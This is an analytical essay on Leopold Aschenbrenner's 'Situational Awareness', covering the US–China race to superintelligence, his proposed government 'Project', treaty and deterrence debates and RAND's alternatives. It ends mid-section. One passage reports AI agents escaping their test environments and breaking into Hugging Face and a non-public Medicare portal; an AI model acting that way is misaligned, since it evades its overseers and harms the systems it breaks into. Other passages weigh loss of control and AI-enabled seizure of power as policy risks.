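# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and the US–China race to superintelligence

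## What does Aschenbrenner argue about China and superintelligence?

*Situational Awareness* is a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its Superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves. In the essays, he forecast that AI would be able to do the work of AI researchers around 2027 and would far surpass human intelligence by 2030. He concluded that the first country to build such superintelligent AI would be able to defeat any other, that China would try to be first, and that the United States and its allies therefore had to build it before China did.

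Fortune (2025) reported that Aschenbrenner was born in Germany and began his career at the philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, according to 虎嗅网's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026), a Chinese commentary on his career. The essays came out on 4 June, and in September he founded an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, to bet on AI. An AI governance expert told Fortune (2025) that the essays were a big achievement but their ideas were not new. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, told the magazine that this was the document "some general or national security person" would read and want to act on.

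### The chain of premises

Aschenbrenner does not number his steps, but the argument has six.

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives around 2027. AGI is AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that people do. Aschenbrenner's marker is a system able to do the entire job of an AI researcher or engineer, with no physical skills required, and *Retrospective Book Review* gives his starting point as AGI in 2027 being "strikingly plausible". He got there by extending two trends. Compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again, which together makes a tenfold gain each year.

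2. An intelligence explosion follows, meaning a rapid rise in AI ability once AI systems do the research that improves AI. What sets it off is an AI that can take a human researcher's place, or a "drop in AI researcher", as Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, puts it. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million such systems making ten years of progress in one.

3. By 2030 the result is superintelligence, AI much smarter than the smartest humans.

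4. Whoever leads gains a decisive military advantage, one large enough to defeat a rival, including its nuclear forces, without serious losses. A lead here is the time by which one side reaches a given level of AI ability before the other. Aschenbrenner thinks that one to three years would be enough, on the model of the Gulf War of 1991, and that a few months might be.

5. China can compete. Once the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs the country, takes AGI seriously, it can build more power plants and data centres than the United States and steal what it has not invented.

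6. The United States therefore has to win, at the head of a coalition of democracies and preferably with about two years to spare, and private companies cannot do this on their own.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected within two months that the first step of the argument, the case for AGI by 2027, rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny. The geopolitical argument depends less on that date than on how fast AI improves afterward. It would still hold if AGI arrived in 2032 and a one-year intelligence explosion followed. It would fail if AGI arrived in 2027 but twenty years of ordinary progress followed, because six months of ordinary progress is too small a lead to make any army obsolete. Aschenbrenner states this condition himself when he says that months could be decisive *if* the explosion is rapid.

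Aschenbrenner's claim about China is more conditional than its tone suggests. In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on the race, he says that Chinese models were at best on a par with those of second-tier American labs, and that Western labs' better algorithms might soon give them as much advantage as a cluster of chips ten or even a hundred times larger. That would be a fairly comfortable lead, but he thinks theft would erase it. The thieves could take either the algorithms or the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so that anyone who copies them has the model. US export controls, which limit foreign sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools, do not prevent this. He also grants that the CCP might prove incompetent, or might stifle AI out of fear for its own rule. He thinks the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort, but he does not claim to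 have seen one.

### The Project

The Project is Aschenbrenner's name for the US government effort that he expects to take charge of building superintelligence. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he bases his account of how it will start on two precedents, Covid and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. Einstein's letter of warning went to the President in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 to support his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects officials to be similarly slow to respond to AI until something changes their minds. This could be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI helping a novice make a bioweapon or hacking critical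 systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. He expects the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027 and The Project to be running by 2028 at the latest.

The government project Aschenbrenner expects need not mean nationalisation, with lab researchers on the military payroll, although he allows that it might. He compares it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Through defence contracts or something similar, the cloud computing companies, the AI labs and the government would form a joint venture, into which the labs would "voluntarily" merge. The quotation marks are his, and he uses them again for the commitments that AI labs made to the White House in 2023. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. The core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a facility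 for handling secrets. They would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and the government would physically defend the data centres.

Aschenbrenner points out in a note that this arrangement is very private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. Companies make components for nuclear weapons, but none may ever possess an assembled one. He also expects the companies to return to civilian business once the dangerous period has passed. The government would keep the military uses while firms sold other products, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

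Aschenbrenner argues against leaving superintelligence to private labs under regulation. His main reason is security, which he considers almost sufficient on its own. A private company probably cannot hold out against a Chinese intelligence service that has made stealing the model weights its first priority. He also opposes releasing the most advanced systems as open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, because that would give the CCP American superintelligence. He is content to see models a couple of years behind the best released. He also thinks regulation is too slow. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week and somebody has to decide, on ambiguous measurements, whether to delay the next training run by three months while intelligence reports indicate that China is racing ahead with stolen weights. He thinks startups under commercial pressure would not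 make that decision well. He is not confident that a government would either, but he thinks it has better odds.

He places two groups of countries around the American core. He models the inner group on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. This group would include Britain, for Google DeepMind; Japan and South Korea, for their place in the chip supply chain; and other NATO countries, for a broader industrial base. The outer group, which could include non-democracies, would get an offer modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Countries in this group would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that nobody would use it offensively against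 them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on applications with both civilian and military uses.

Nearly all of these parts come from nuclear history. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the habit of borrowing from that history has steered AI policy off course. The nuclear analogy is weakest for the offer to the outer group of countries. A country can run a power reactor without owning a bomb, but a single superintelligent system could design both medicines and weapons. The United States and its closest allies would presumably keep the system and share what it produces as the "peaceful benefits". The outer group would then depend on them far more than the buyer of a reactor depends on its supplier.

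Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive, not normative: the US government will not let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence by itself. His forecast, which includes dates, could therefore prove right or wrong regardless of whether the policy is wise. But he also advocates the policy. He calls The Project, the government-led effort he predicts, the only sane option, and argues that if it is coming anyway it had better come early, since officials will need a couple of years to secure the labs and get a merged organisation working. A reader in government who accepted the forecast would find it hard not to take it as advice. He leaves open when The Project will start, which allies will join and whether it will be any good.

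### Two contenders, then one leader

Aschenbrenner describes the race as one between two dominant powers, China and the United States with its allies. The allies contribute talent, chips and factories to the American effort. He worries about what Russia, Iran and North Korea might do with stolen model weights, but he outlines no path by which any of them would reach superintelligence through its own research.

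Aschenbrenner wants the race to end in a nearly unipolar world, with a single dominant power. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, it would offer China a deal. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would give it a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and a nonproliferation regime under which no further states acquire superintelligence of their own. He expects China to agree because it will know that it has lost. The offer is also meant to head off a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the Western effort. The world would not be fully unipolar, because the CCP would still govern China and the closest allies would have some say over how the coalition uses its power. American strength would sustain the arrangement, as he says it sustained the nuclear one.

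Aschenbrenner has no faith in a treaty between equals while the race is close, and the settlement he proposes depends on the United States first gaining a clear lead. But if a lead in superintelligence would let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces with little loss to itself, China would have no means of holding the United States to its guarantee. It would have to rely on American goodwill under the president who made the offer and every later one. A Chinese government that expected such an offer would have good reason to try hard to avoid losing the race, or to disrupt the leader before the offer came.

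### The argument from permanent dictatorship

All this assumes that Chinese dominance would be much worse than American dominance. Aschenbrenner supports that assumption by reciting the CCP's record at length, but also by arguing that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. He observes that past dictatorships always ended. Rulers had to rely on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup, and on a population that might revolt. Superintelligence could remove those dangers. A robotic army and police force, programmed for perfect obedience to one leader, would not mutiny. AI systems could watch every citizen for signs of dissent and check suspicions with nearly perfect lie detection. A dictator with these tools could permanently enforce his party's version of the truth.

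He objects to this without claiming that American values are the right ones. He says he supports freedom and democracy because he does not know what the right values are, so a society needs ways to find and correct its mistakes. A permanent dictatorship would end that process, and would end it everywhere if it dominated the world. This is the strongest part of the essay's moral case because readers need only believe that power in the United States can still change hands, even if they don't think well of the country.

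The same argument applies to the United States. Robots that obey a single leader would make mutinies and coups impossible in Washington as well as in Beijing, and a state with a decisive advantage over all others is dangerous to them whatever its constitution. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this. He writes that anyone who holds such power will find it hard to resist using it, and he thinks it quite plausible that the head of a private lab could overthrow the US government. The lab head would not even need his employees' cooperation, he argues, since AI would by then have replaced most of them.

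Aschenbrenner proposes putting superintelligence under a public chain of command. He argues that courts, laws, elections and the habits of a professional military have restrained the American state for more than two centuries, even though its armed forces could already seize power, while the special governance structures of AI labs failed the first time anyone tested them. He would not repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from Congress and even the Vice President, and he suggests requiring Senate confirmation for the key officials of The Project. Allies in the inner coalition would provide a further check.

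Aschenbrenner's argument is persuasive as a reason to prefer an elected government to a chief executive, but it does less to show that the government itself would stay under control. One safeguard he names is that generals refuse to follow illegal orders, yet a few pages earlier he explained how an obedient robot army makes such refusals irrelevant. The old checks would survive only if somebody deliberately built them into the new forces, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances of The Project would operate. Domestic checks also don't protect foreigners. The only external restraint in the design is the allies' consent, and his own precedent is discouraging, since Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, a year after the war ended.

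Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China is hard to reconcile with his fear of a dictatorship that can never fall. The deal would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would give it a share of the new technology, leaving the likeliest candidate for such a dictatorship in place. The limits on dual-use applications might cover surveillance and robotic police, but Aschenbrenner does not say that they would, and the CCP might see a demand to give up its instruments of domestic control as interference.

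### The letter of November 2026

Aschenbrenner has since shortened his timetable. In the essays he had given 2030 as the date for superintelligence, but in a letter to his investors dated 24 November 2026 he expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026). He expects Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to fully automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November, and automated researchers to surpass human ones by the end of the year, according to a Chinese news report on the letter, *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (凤凰网, 2026).

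The evidence for this is better than what he had in 2024, when AI that could automate research was still hypothetical. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a long summary of the letter, reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with about 80% of the speed-up due to AI's help in research. Aschenbrenner's own figure for AI progress overall is 1.5 to 2 times the old pace. His firm's model gives a median of three years' progress in 2027, with a range of two to six. To reach that median, the pace would have to rise by another 50% to 100% within about a year. He concedes that researchers may write fifty times as much code with AI's help and still run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips. 凤凰网 reports a note in which he says that the curve leading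 to 95% automation is an assumption, not a fit to data.

Aschenbrenner has a large financial interest in being right. Anthropic, one of the labs that The Project would presumably absorb, is his fund's largest private holding and had risen about 14.8-fold by the time it went public. The fund as a whole, which Fortune (2026) put at $45 billion at its height, lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 after bets it had made on AI shares with borrowed money went wrong.

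The new dates also leave less time for the 2024 plan. In the essays, The Project starts around 2027 and superintelligence arrives by 2030, which gives the government two or three years to secure the labs, merge them and prepare its officials. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, a project that starts on the original schedule has about a year, and one that starts late has no time at all. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that if the government stepped in only at the very end, the secrets and model weights would already have been stolen.

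## Would a lead in superintelligence bring military dominance, and would racing for it be safe?

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on his claim that a short lead in superintelligence would let one country defeat any other. If that claim is false, the United States still has reason to want better AI than China's, just as it wants better aircraft, but little reason to merge its labs or rule out a treaty.

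### From the Gulf War to a nuclear first strike

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his model for the military effect of a lead in superintelligence. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An attacker normally needs three to five times the defender's manpower to dislodge entrenched troops, but the American-led coalition had at best equal numbers and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

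He thinks superintelligence could open a gap like that very quickly. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and robot factories would produce the new weapons in huge numbers. He imagines the twentieth century at that speed, with armies going from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

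Nuclear weapons normally protect the weaker side, because even a side certain to win would not accept losing several cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would likely remove this protection too. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border undetected and sabotage the weapons. Missile defences with thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile could shoot down whatever was left.

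### How long a lead is long enough?

The gap in technology between two countries is the lead multiplied by the pace of progress. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, which gives the figures in the middle column below. The last column gives the pace at which each lead would produce a 20-year gap, the smallest Gulf War gap.

| Lead | Gap at ten times the normal pace | Pace needed for a 20-year gap |
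|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | 7 times normal |
| 2 years | 20 years | 10 times normal |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 times normal |
| 6 months | 5 years | 40 times normal |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 80 times normal |

So a lead of two or three years fits the comparison well. A one-year lead, which Aschenbrenner also thinks might be enough, gives half the gap. A three-month lead gives 2.5 years of progress, and armies whose equipment is 2.5 years apart fight on roughly equal terms.

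His claim that "mere months" could decide the matter therefore needs support other than the Gulf War, and he offers a sudden jump in AI ability. If the intelligence explosion is fast enough, a few months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it, and the leader could use the AI itself as a weapon before building much else. His examples are hacking that shuts down the other side's military, swarms of small drones that threaten every enemy leader, and bioweapons that spare the attacker's own population.

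*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) opposes racing but agrees that a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability. If progress is gradual, rivals can keep up by building their own systems, and they can see the result of the race coming in time to interfere. It is still unclear whether the jump will happen. Aschenbrenner's firm forecasts that AI progress in 2027 will be about three times as fast as before. At that pace, a three-month lead would be worth about nine months of progress at the old pace. That would be useful, but probably not enough to disarm a nuclear power. For that, progress would have to speed up a great deal more in 2028.

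Hacking is the most plausible of his quick weapons, and AI systems have already done some of it unprompted. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, reports that over the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. But those were civilian systems. To make a nuclear first strike safe, a hack would have to disable silos, command posts and submarines at sea within the same hour, with no chance to rehearse on the real targets, and keep them disabled until the attacker had destroyed them. A single submarine that could still fire would ruin the plan. Superhuman hacking might well decide a conventional war, but it is much harder to imagine a president relying on it for a nuclear first strike when failure could destroy several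 American cities.

The slower route, through new weapons, is limited by how long they take to build. Suppose a weapon normally needs ten years to go from idea to trained units, half of it for design and half for testing, manufacture and training. If AI makes only design ten times faster, the total is still five and a half years, so the other stages have to speed up too. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unknown "frictions" could slow things down, and he points to robot factories as the answer. But the economic growth he considers plausible is in the tens of percent a year. At 30%, an economy grows by about 70% in two years and nearly fourteenfold in ten. That would overwhelm a rival within a decade, as he says, but two years of it would not supply thousands of interceptors for every missile. A two-year lead could still bring a large conventional advantage, because a government could convert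 existing factories and cheap drones need much less industry than warships do.

The nuclear claim holds only if almost no warheads get through. As an example of good missile defence, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders stopped "99%". If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, three would have got through. A commenter under *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay from July 2024, also doubted that the mouse-sized drones could carry big enough batteries to do much. And a nuclear state would act before its deterrent failed. It could build more missiles, scatter them, or prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack, which would make any crisis more dangerous for both sides.

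Even a country with a real lead in AI needs a workable plan for using it militarily. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that without an account of how AI leads to victory, a country might gain impressive capability but little benefit from it. Aschenbrenner gives such an account for a lead of several years, but for a lead of months he only lists possibilities.

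### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead because he thinks a close race would be reckless. During the intelligence explosion, researchers will have to establish whether they can trust and control systems much smarter than themselves. That could mean pausing for six months, or moving a large share of compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it probably would not pause.

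But Aschenbrenner also relies on the same two-year lead for military dominance. At ten times the normal pace, the 18 months left after a six-month pause would be worth 15 years of progress, less than the Gulf War gap. To pause for six months and keep a 20-year advantage, the United States would need to start two and a half years ahead. With a smaller lead, it would have to give up some military advantage for safety, which a government that considered 20 years the threshold for dominance would be reluctant to do.

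In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman expects this reluctance. He draws on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares a threat to survival and the audience accepts it. Measures that were unthinkable then become acceptable. Futerman thinks that Aschenbrenner is making such a declaration about China on behalf of the nation, and so helping to create the race he says he is only predicting. Once officials see AI supremacy as a condition of national survival, they will not easily let the labs slow down, however far ahead they are. His precedents are the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials believed they were in a race they were in fact winning, and the Manhattan Project, which carried on after the German bomb programme had failed. These cases show that governments misjudge races, though not that a government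 could never pause. Aschenbrenner still needs officials who were alarmed enough to spend trillions to calm down and stop.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts more of the argument. He agrees that the labs need far better security and that a lead of months in true superintelligence could be decisive. He disagrees about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Aschenbrenner regards it as a difficult engineering problem that people could probably solve with a few years' margin. Mowshowitz thinks it is much harder, and that people may have to get it right on the first attempt. He thinks the plan works only within a narrow range of difficulty, where alignment is hard enough that the United States needs the extra time but easy enough to solve in two years. The leader would also have to recognise the dangerous system before building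 it to know when to pause.

The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which criticizes the "entente" strategy, a plan for a coalition of democracies much like Aschenbrenner's. He calls the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Both sides would then lose, whichever finished first, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He wants each country to build "tool AI", which people can control, and to hold back AGI until its makers can give numerical safety guarantees, as jet engine makers do. He expects governments to adopt such standards out of self-interest, much as they regulate drugs and aircraft.

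The incidents of summer 2026 support Tegmark's point that control of AI is lagging behind its ability, although people survived the incidents and could correct them. His alternative, tool AI, is less convincing. He says that AGI would add little to what tool AI can deliver, but a general who believed AGI would bring a decisive advantage would still want it.

Parrack argues that the United States could slow down without a two-year lead. He estimates that it has about nine times China's AI compute. One leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast. American labs could therefore cap their spending on research, keep up with China's pace, and use the remaining chips for safety work, security and ordinary products. This would fail if China stole the results, and Parrack concedes that theft could erase most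 of the research lead overnight. But if he is right about compute, the United States can be cautious now without racing first.

### Can a treaty hold?

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". In a note to *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the arms control of the 1980s is a poor precedent because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. Agreements break down when the permitted level is near zero or the technology is changing fast, because a little cheating then brings a large advantage. If a few months' lead on AGI is decisive, a country could sign the treaty, start a secret crash programme and win before anyone reacted.

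This argument depends on the claim that a lead of a few months would be decisive. If three months of cheating yields 2.5 years of military progress, a treaty with good inspection could survive, because the other side has time to discover the cheating and respond. The treaty could not survive if those three months yield a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Critics who doubt that a short lead is decisive can therefore defend treaties more easily than critics who accept that it is.

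Katzke and Futerman accept the claim for the sake of argument and still think cooperation is rational. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Suppose each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Each state should then do what it expects its rival to do, since holding back scores 10 rather than 2 if the rival holds back, and racing scores 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Holding back has the higher expected score whenever the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine.

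This result depends on the score of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone scores 9, cooperating is the better choice only when the chance that the rival also cooperates is above one half. If it scores more than 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each acts rationally and both end up worse off. Katzke and Futerman keep the score low because they expect even a lone racer to face war, loss of control and the collapse of its own democracy. Aschenbrenner would put it much higher, since he thinks a careful leader with enough time could control superintelligence and use it well. They disagree about treaties largely because they disagree about alignment.

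Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state does race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. A treaty has to bring the chance of China building it below 10%, which requires inspectors. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems doubtful for commercial labs that use the same chips to serve customers and do research, because inspectors would have to know what the chips were being used for as well as where they were.

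Other models also leave room for an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once a model of the race includes the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. These models show that breakout is not inevitable, but their results depend on how bad the players believe a race would be, and Washington and Beijing would have to agree on that.

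AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, is designed to remove the temptation. In it, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and accepts "mutually assured compute destruction". A country that broke such a deal would presumably start with no secret knowledge and put its own data centres at risk.

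In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman complains that Aschenbrenner hardly considers any of this and dismisses a pause in a single phrase. Futerman adds that an agreement may be easier to reach before superintelligence exists. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not.

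### Would rivals let the leader win?

A rival that believes superintelligence will neutralise its nuclear deterrent has a strong motive to attack before another country finishes building it. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project gives America no lead if China can steal the results, and that China may use force if it can't. They see three ways to avoid an attack, none of which helps Aschenbrenner's argument. China might not have recognised the significance of superintelligence, but then America would have no one to race. America might try to hide its project, but the data centres and their power supply are too conspicuous. Or China might expect to win, but then the race is close and there is no margin for safety.

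China could also attack without nuclear weapons, by hacking the data centres or hitting them with conventional weapons, and it might judge that both sides would keep such a war limited. Futerman notes that war seems to be the default outcome in Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the development of advanced AI. This is weak evidence about governments, because players in a game risk nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

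Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their doctrine mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state sees a rival bid for sole control of superintelligence, the rival might succeed and dominate it, or lose control of the AI and harm everyone. Either way, the state has reason to sabotage the project, first by spying and hacking and, as a last resort, by striking the data centres. If every major power knows this, none will make the bid. On this view, The Project would invite sabotage by gathering its researchers and chips at guarded sites.

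The RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of them returned to it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which argues that the threat is not credible. In his view, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. He adds that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack.

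These are good reasons to doubt that MAIM would produce a stable peace, but they give less reason to think racing would be safe. A threat that is too vague to deter can still end in an attack. A frightened government may act on poor intelligence, or it might think a few successful acts of sabotage are worth attempting even if they could not stop the whole programme.

Aschenbrenner anticipated much of this. He writes in *Situational Awareness* that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", and in a note he describes a limited window in which everyone will want to disable the enemy's clusters before somebody gains a permanent lead. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post on his record, he wants nuclear deterrence to cover strikes on American data centres. That might deter bombs or missiles, but it would hardly deter a hack that quietly ruins a training run, because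 no one would believe a threat to answer that with nuclear weapons. Deterrence also weakens as one side nears superintelligence, if its rival thinks it will soon be defenceless anyway.

His other answer, the deal he would offer China, comes only after the most dangerous period. He does not say that racing is safe. He thinks a large American lead is the least dangerous option because a close race would be worse and a treaty would fail. So far, critics have mostly shown that his option is dangerous, but they have to show that one of the others would work.

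### RAND's alternative

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, has proposed a strategy that does not depend on settling these arguments first. RAND calls it "Freedom of Action", and it aims to secure an American advantage while ensuring that humanity survives and keeps control over its future. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the strategy in his newsletter on AI research, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026).

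RAND sets out seven possible strategies. Dominance, in which the United States leads and suppresses other programmes, is the closest to Aschenbrenner's. Under co-development, the United States would build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China. A moratorium would halt development above some threshold worldwide, with verification. Under deterrence, the United States would stop its own most advanced work and prevent others from continuing theirs, by force if necessary. The other three are preparedness through informal cooperation, acceleration through market competition, and, if everything else fails, hardened settlements where some people could survive.

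The right choice depends on five unknowns:

- how close AI is to being too dangerous to build;
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist;
- whether states can restrain themselves;
- whether one actor can gain a decisive advantage;
- whether technology controls can hold back a rival's programme.

Aschenbrenner's plan requires that coexistence be possible and that a lead in superintelligence bring decisive advantage. He also assumes that restraint will fail. If the lead would not bring decisive advantage, America will have provoked its rivals in pursuit of something it cannot get, and if restraint could have worked, it will have passed up a safer agreement.

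RAND would instead spend money now on measures useful under several of these strategies. The government would track AI progress and compute at home and abroad, develop technology for verifying agreements, fund safety research, modernise the security agencies and write emergency plans. Better knowledge of Chinese data centres, for example, would help a country whether it wanted to win the race or check compliance with a treaty.

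Two other RAND papers share this caution. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that any good outcome needs a security order stable enough for people to work out how to live with advanced AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster during the race instead of trying to win it or slow it. The country could, for instance, make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's new weapons.

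Clark points out that keeping options open is expensive, and he thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration, with little investment in the ability to slow down. The options also expire. A moratorium is possible only while there is still development left to halt, and a government cannot improvise a way to verify one in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

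## Is this a two-country race, and is China running it?

Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. By late 2026 Chinese labs had come much closer to the American leaders, but mostly by other means.

### Chips and electricity

China can make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the generation that Nvidia used for its A100 AI chip. Newer generations are hard to make without extreme ultraviolet machines, which China cannot buy. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that "7nm is enough!" He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip, at about $17,000, was two to three times worse per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip, but argued that this would hardly matter at the scale of a data centre. Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for 50% to 60%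 of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing is therefore at most 12% of a data centre's cost, and tripling it would raise the total by less than a quarter.

That calculation covers the price of the chips but not how many China can make, which Aschenbrenner himself called a "critical open question". The evidence so far is against him. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones need more energy for the same work. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay in a Party theory journal, Yang Jianlei (杨, 2026) concedes that China still depends on other countries for high-end training chips.

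Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the tighter limit. The trillion-dollar cluster he imagined would need 100 gigawatts, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He was right about China's advantage in power, which Yang also lists first among the country's strengths. Zhou Li (周, 2026) reports in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* a widespread view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main constraint on AI. That may be true for American companies, but China is short of chips, not electricity. Its plentiful electricity can make up for chips being inefficient, but not for having too few of them.

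All estimates of Chinese compute are uncertain. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show which chips are inside or how heavily its owner uses them. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, an article by a group of China-policy writers, concludes that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of the national total.

### How Chinese labs keep up with less compute

The gap in ability is much smaller than the gap in compute. In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that a Chinese model had matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The lag is longer for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind that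 October. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that American labs have built but not released.

Part of the explanation is that a large advantage in compute gives a fairly short lead. If gains are tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner assumes, and all else is equal, a lab with *n* times its rival's compute is log₁₀(*n*) years ahead. The table applies this formula to Epoch AI's figure for the two sites and to Parrack's estimates for the two countries and for leading labs.

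| Comparison | American advantage in compute | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 times | 14 months |
| United States and China | 9 times | 11 months |
| A leading lab in each country | 3.5 times | 6 to 7 months |

The last row matters most for comparing models because a single lab trains each model. Chinese labs have cut even that lead roughly in half on general benchmarks, and they have several ways to do so.

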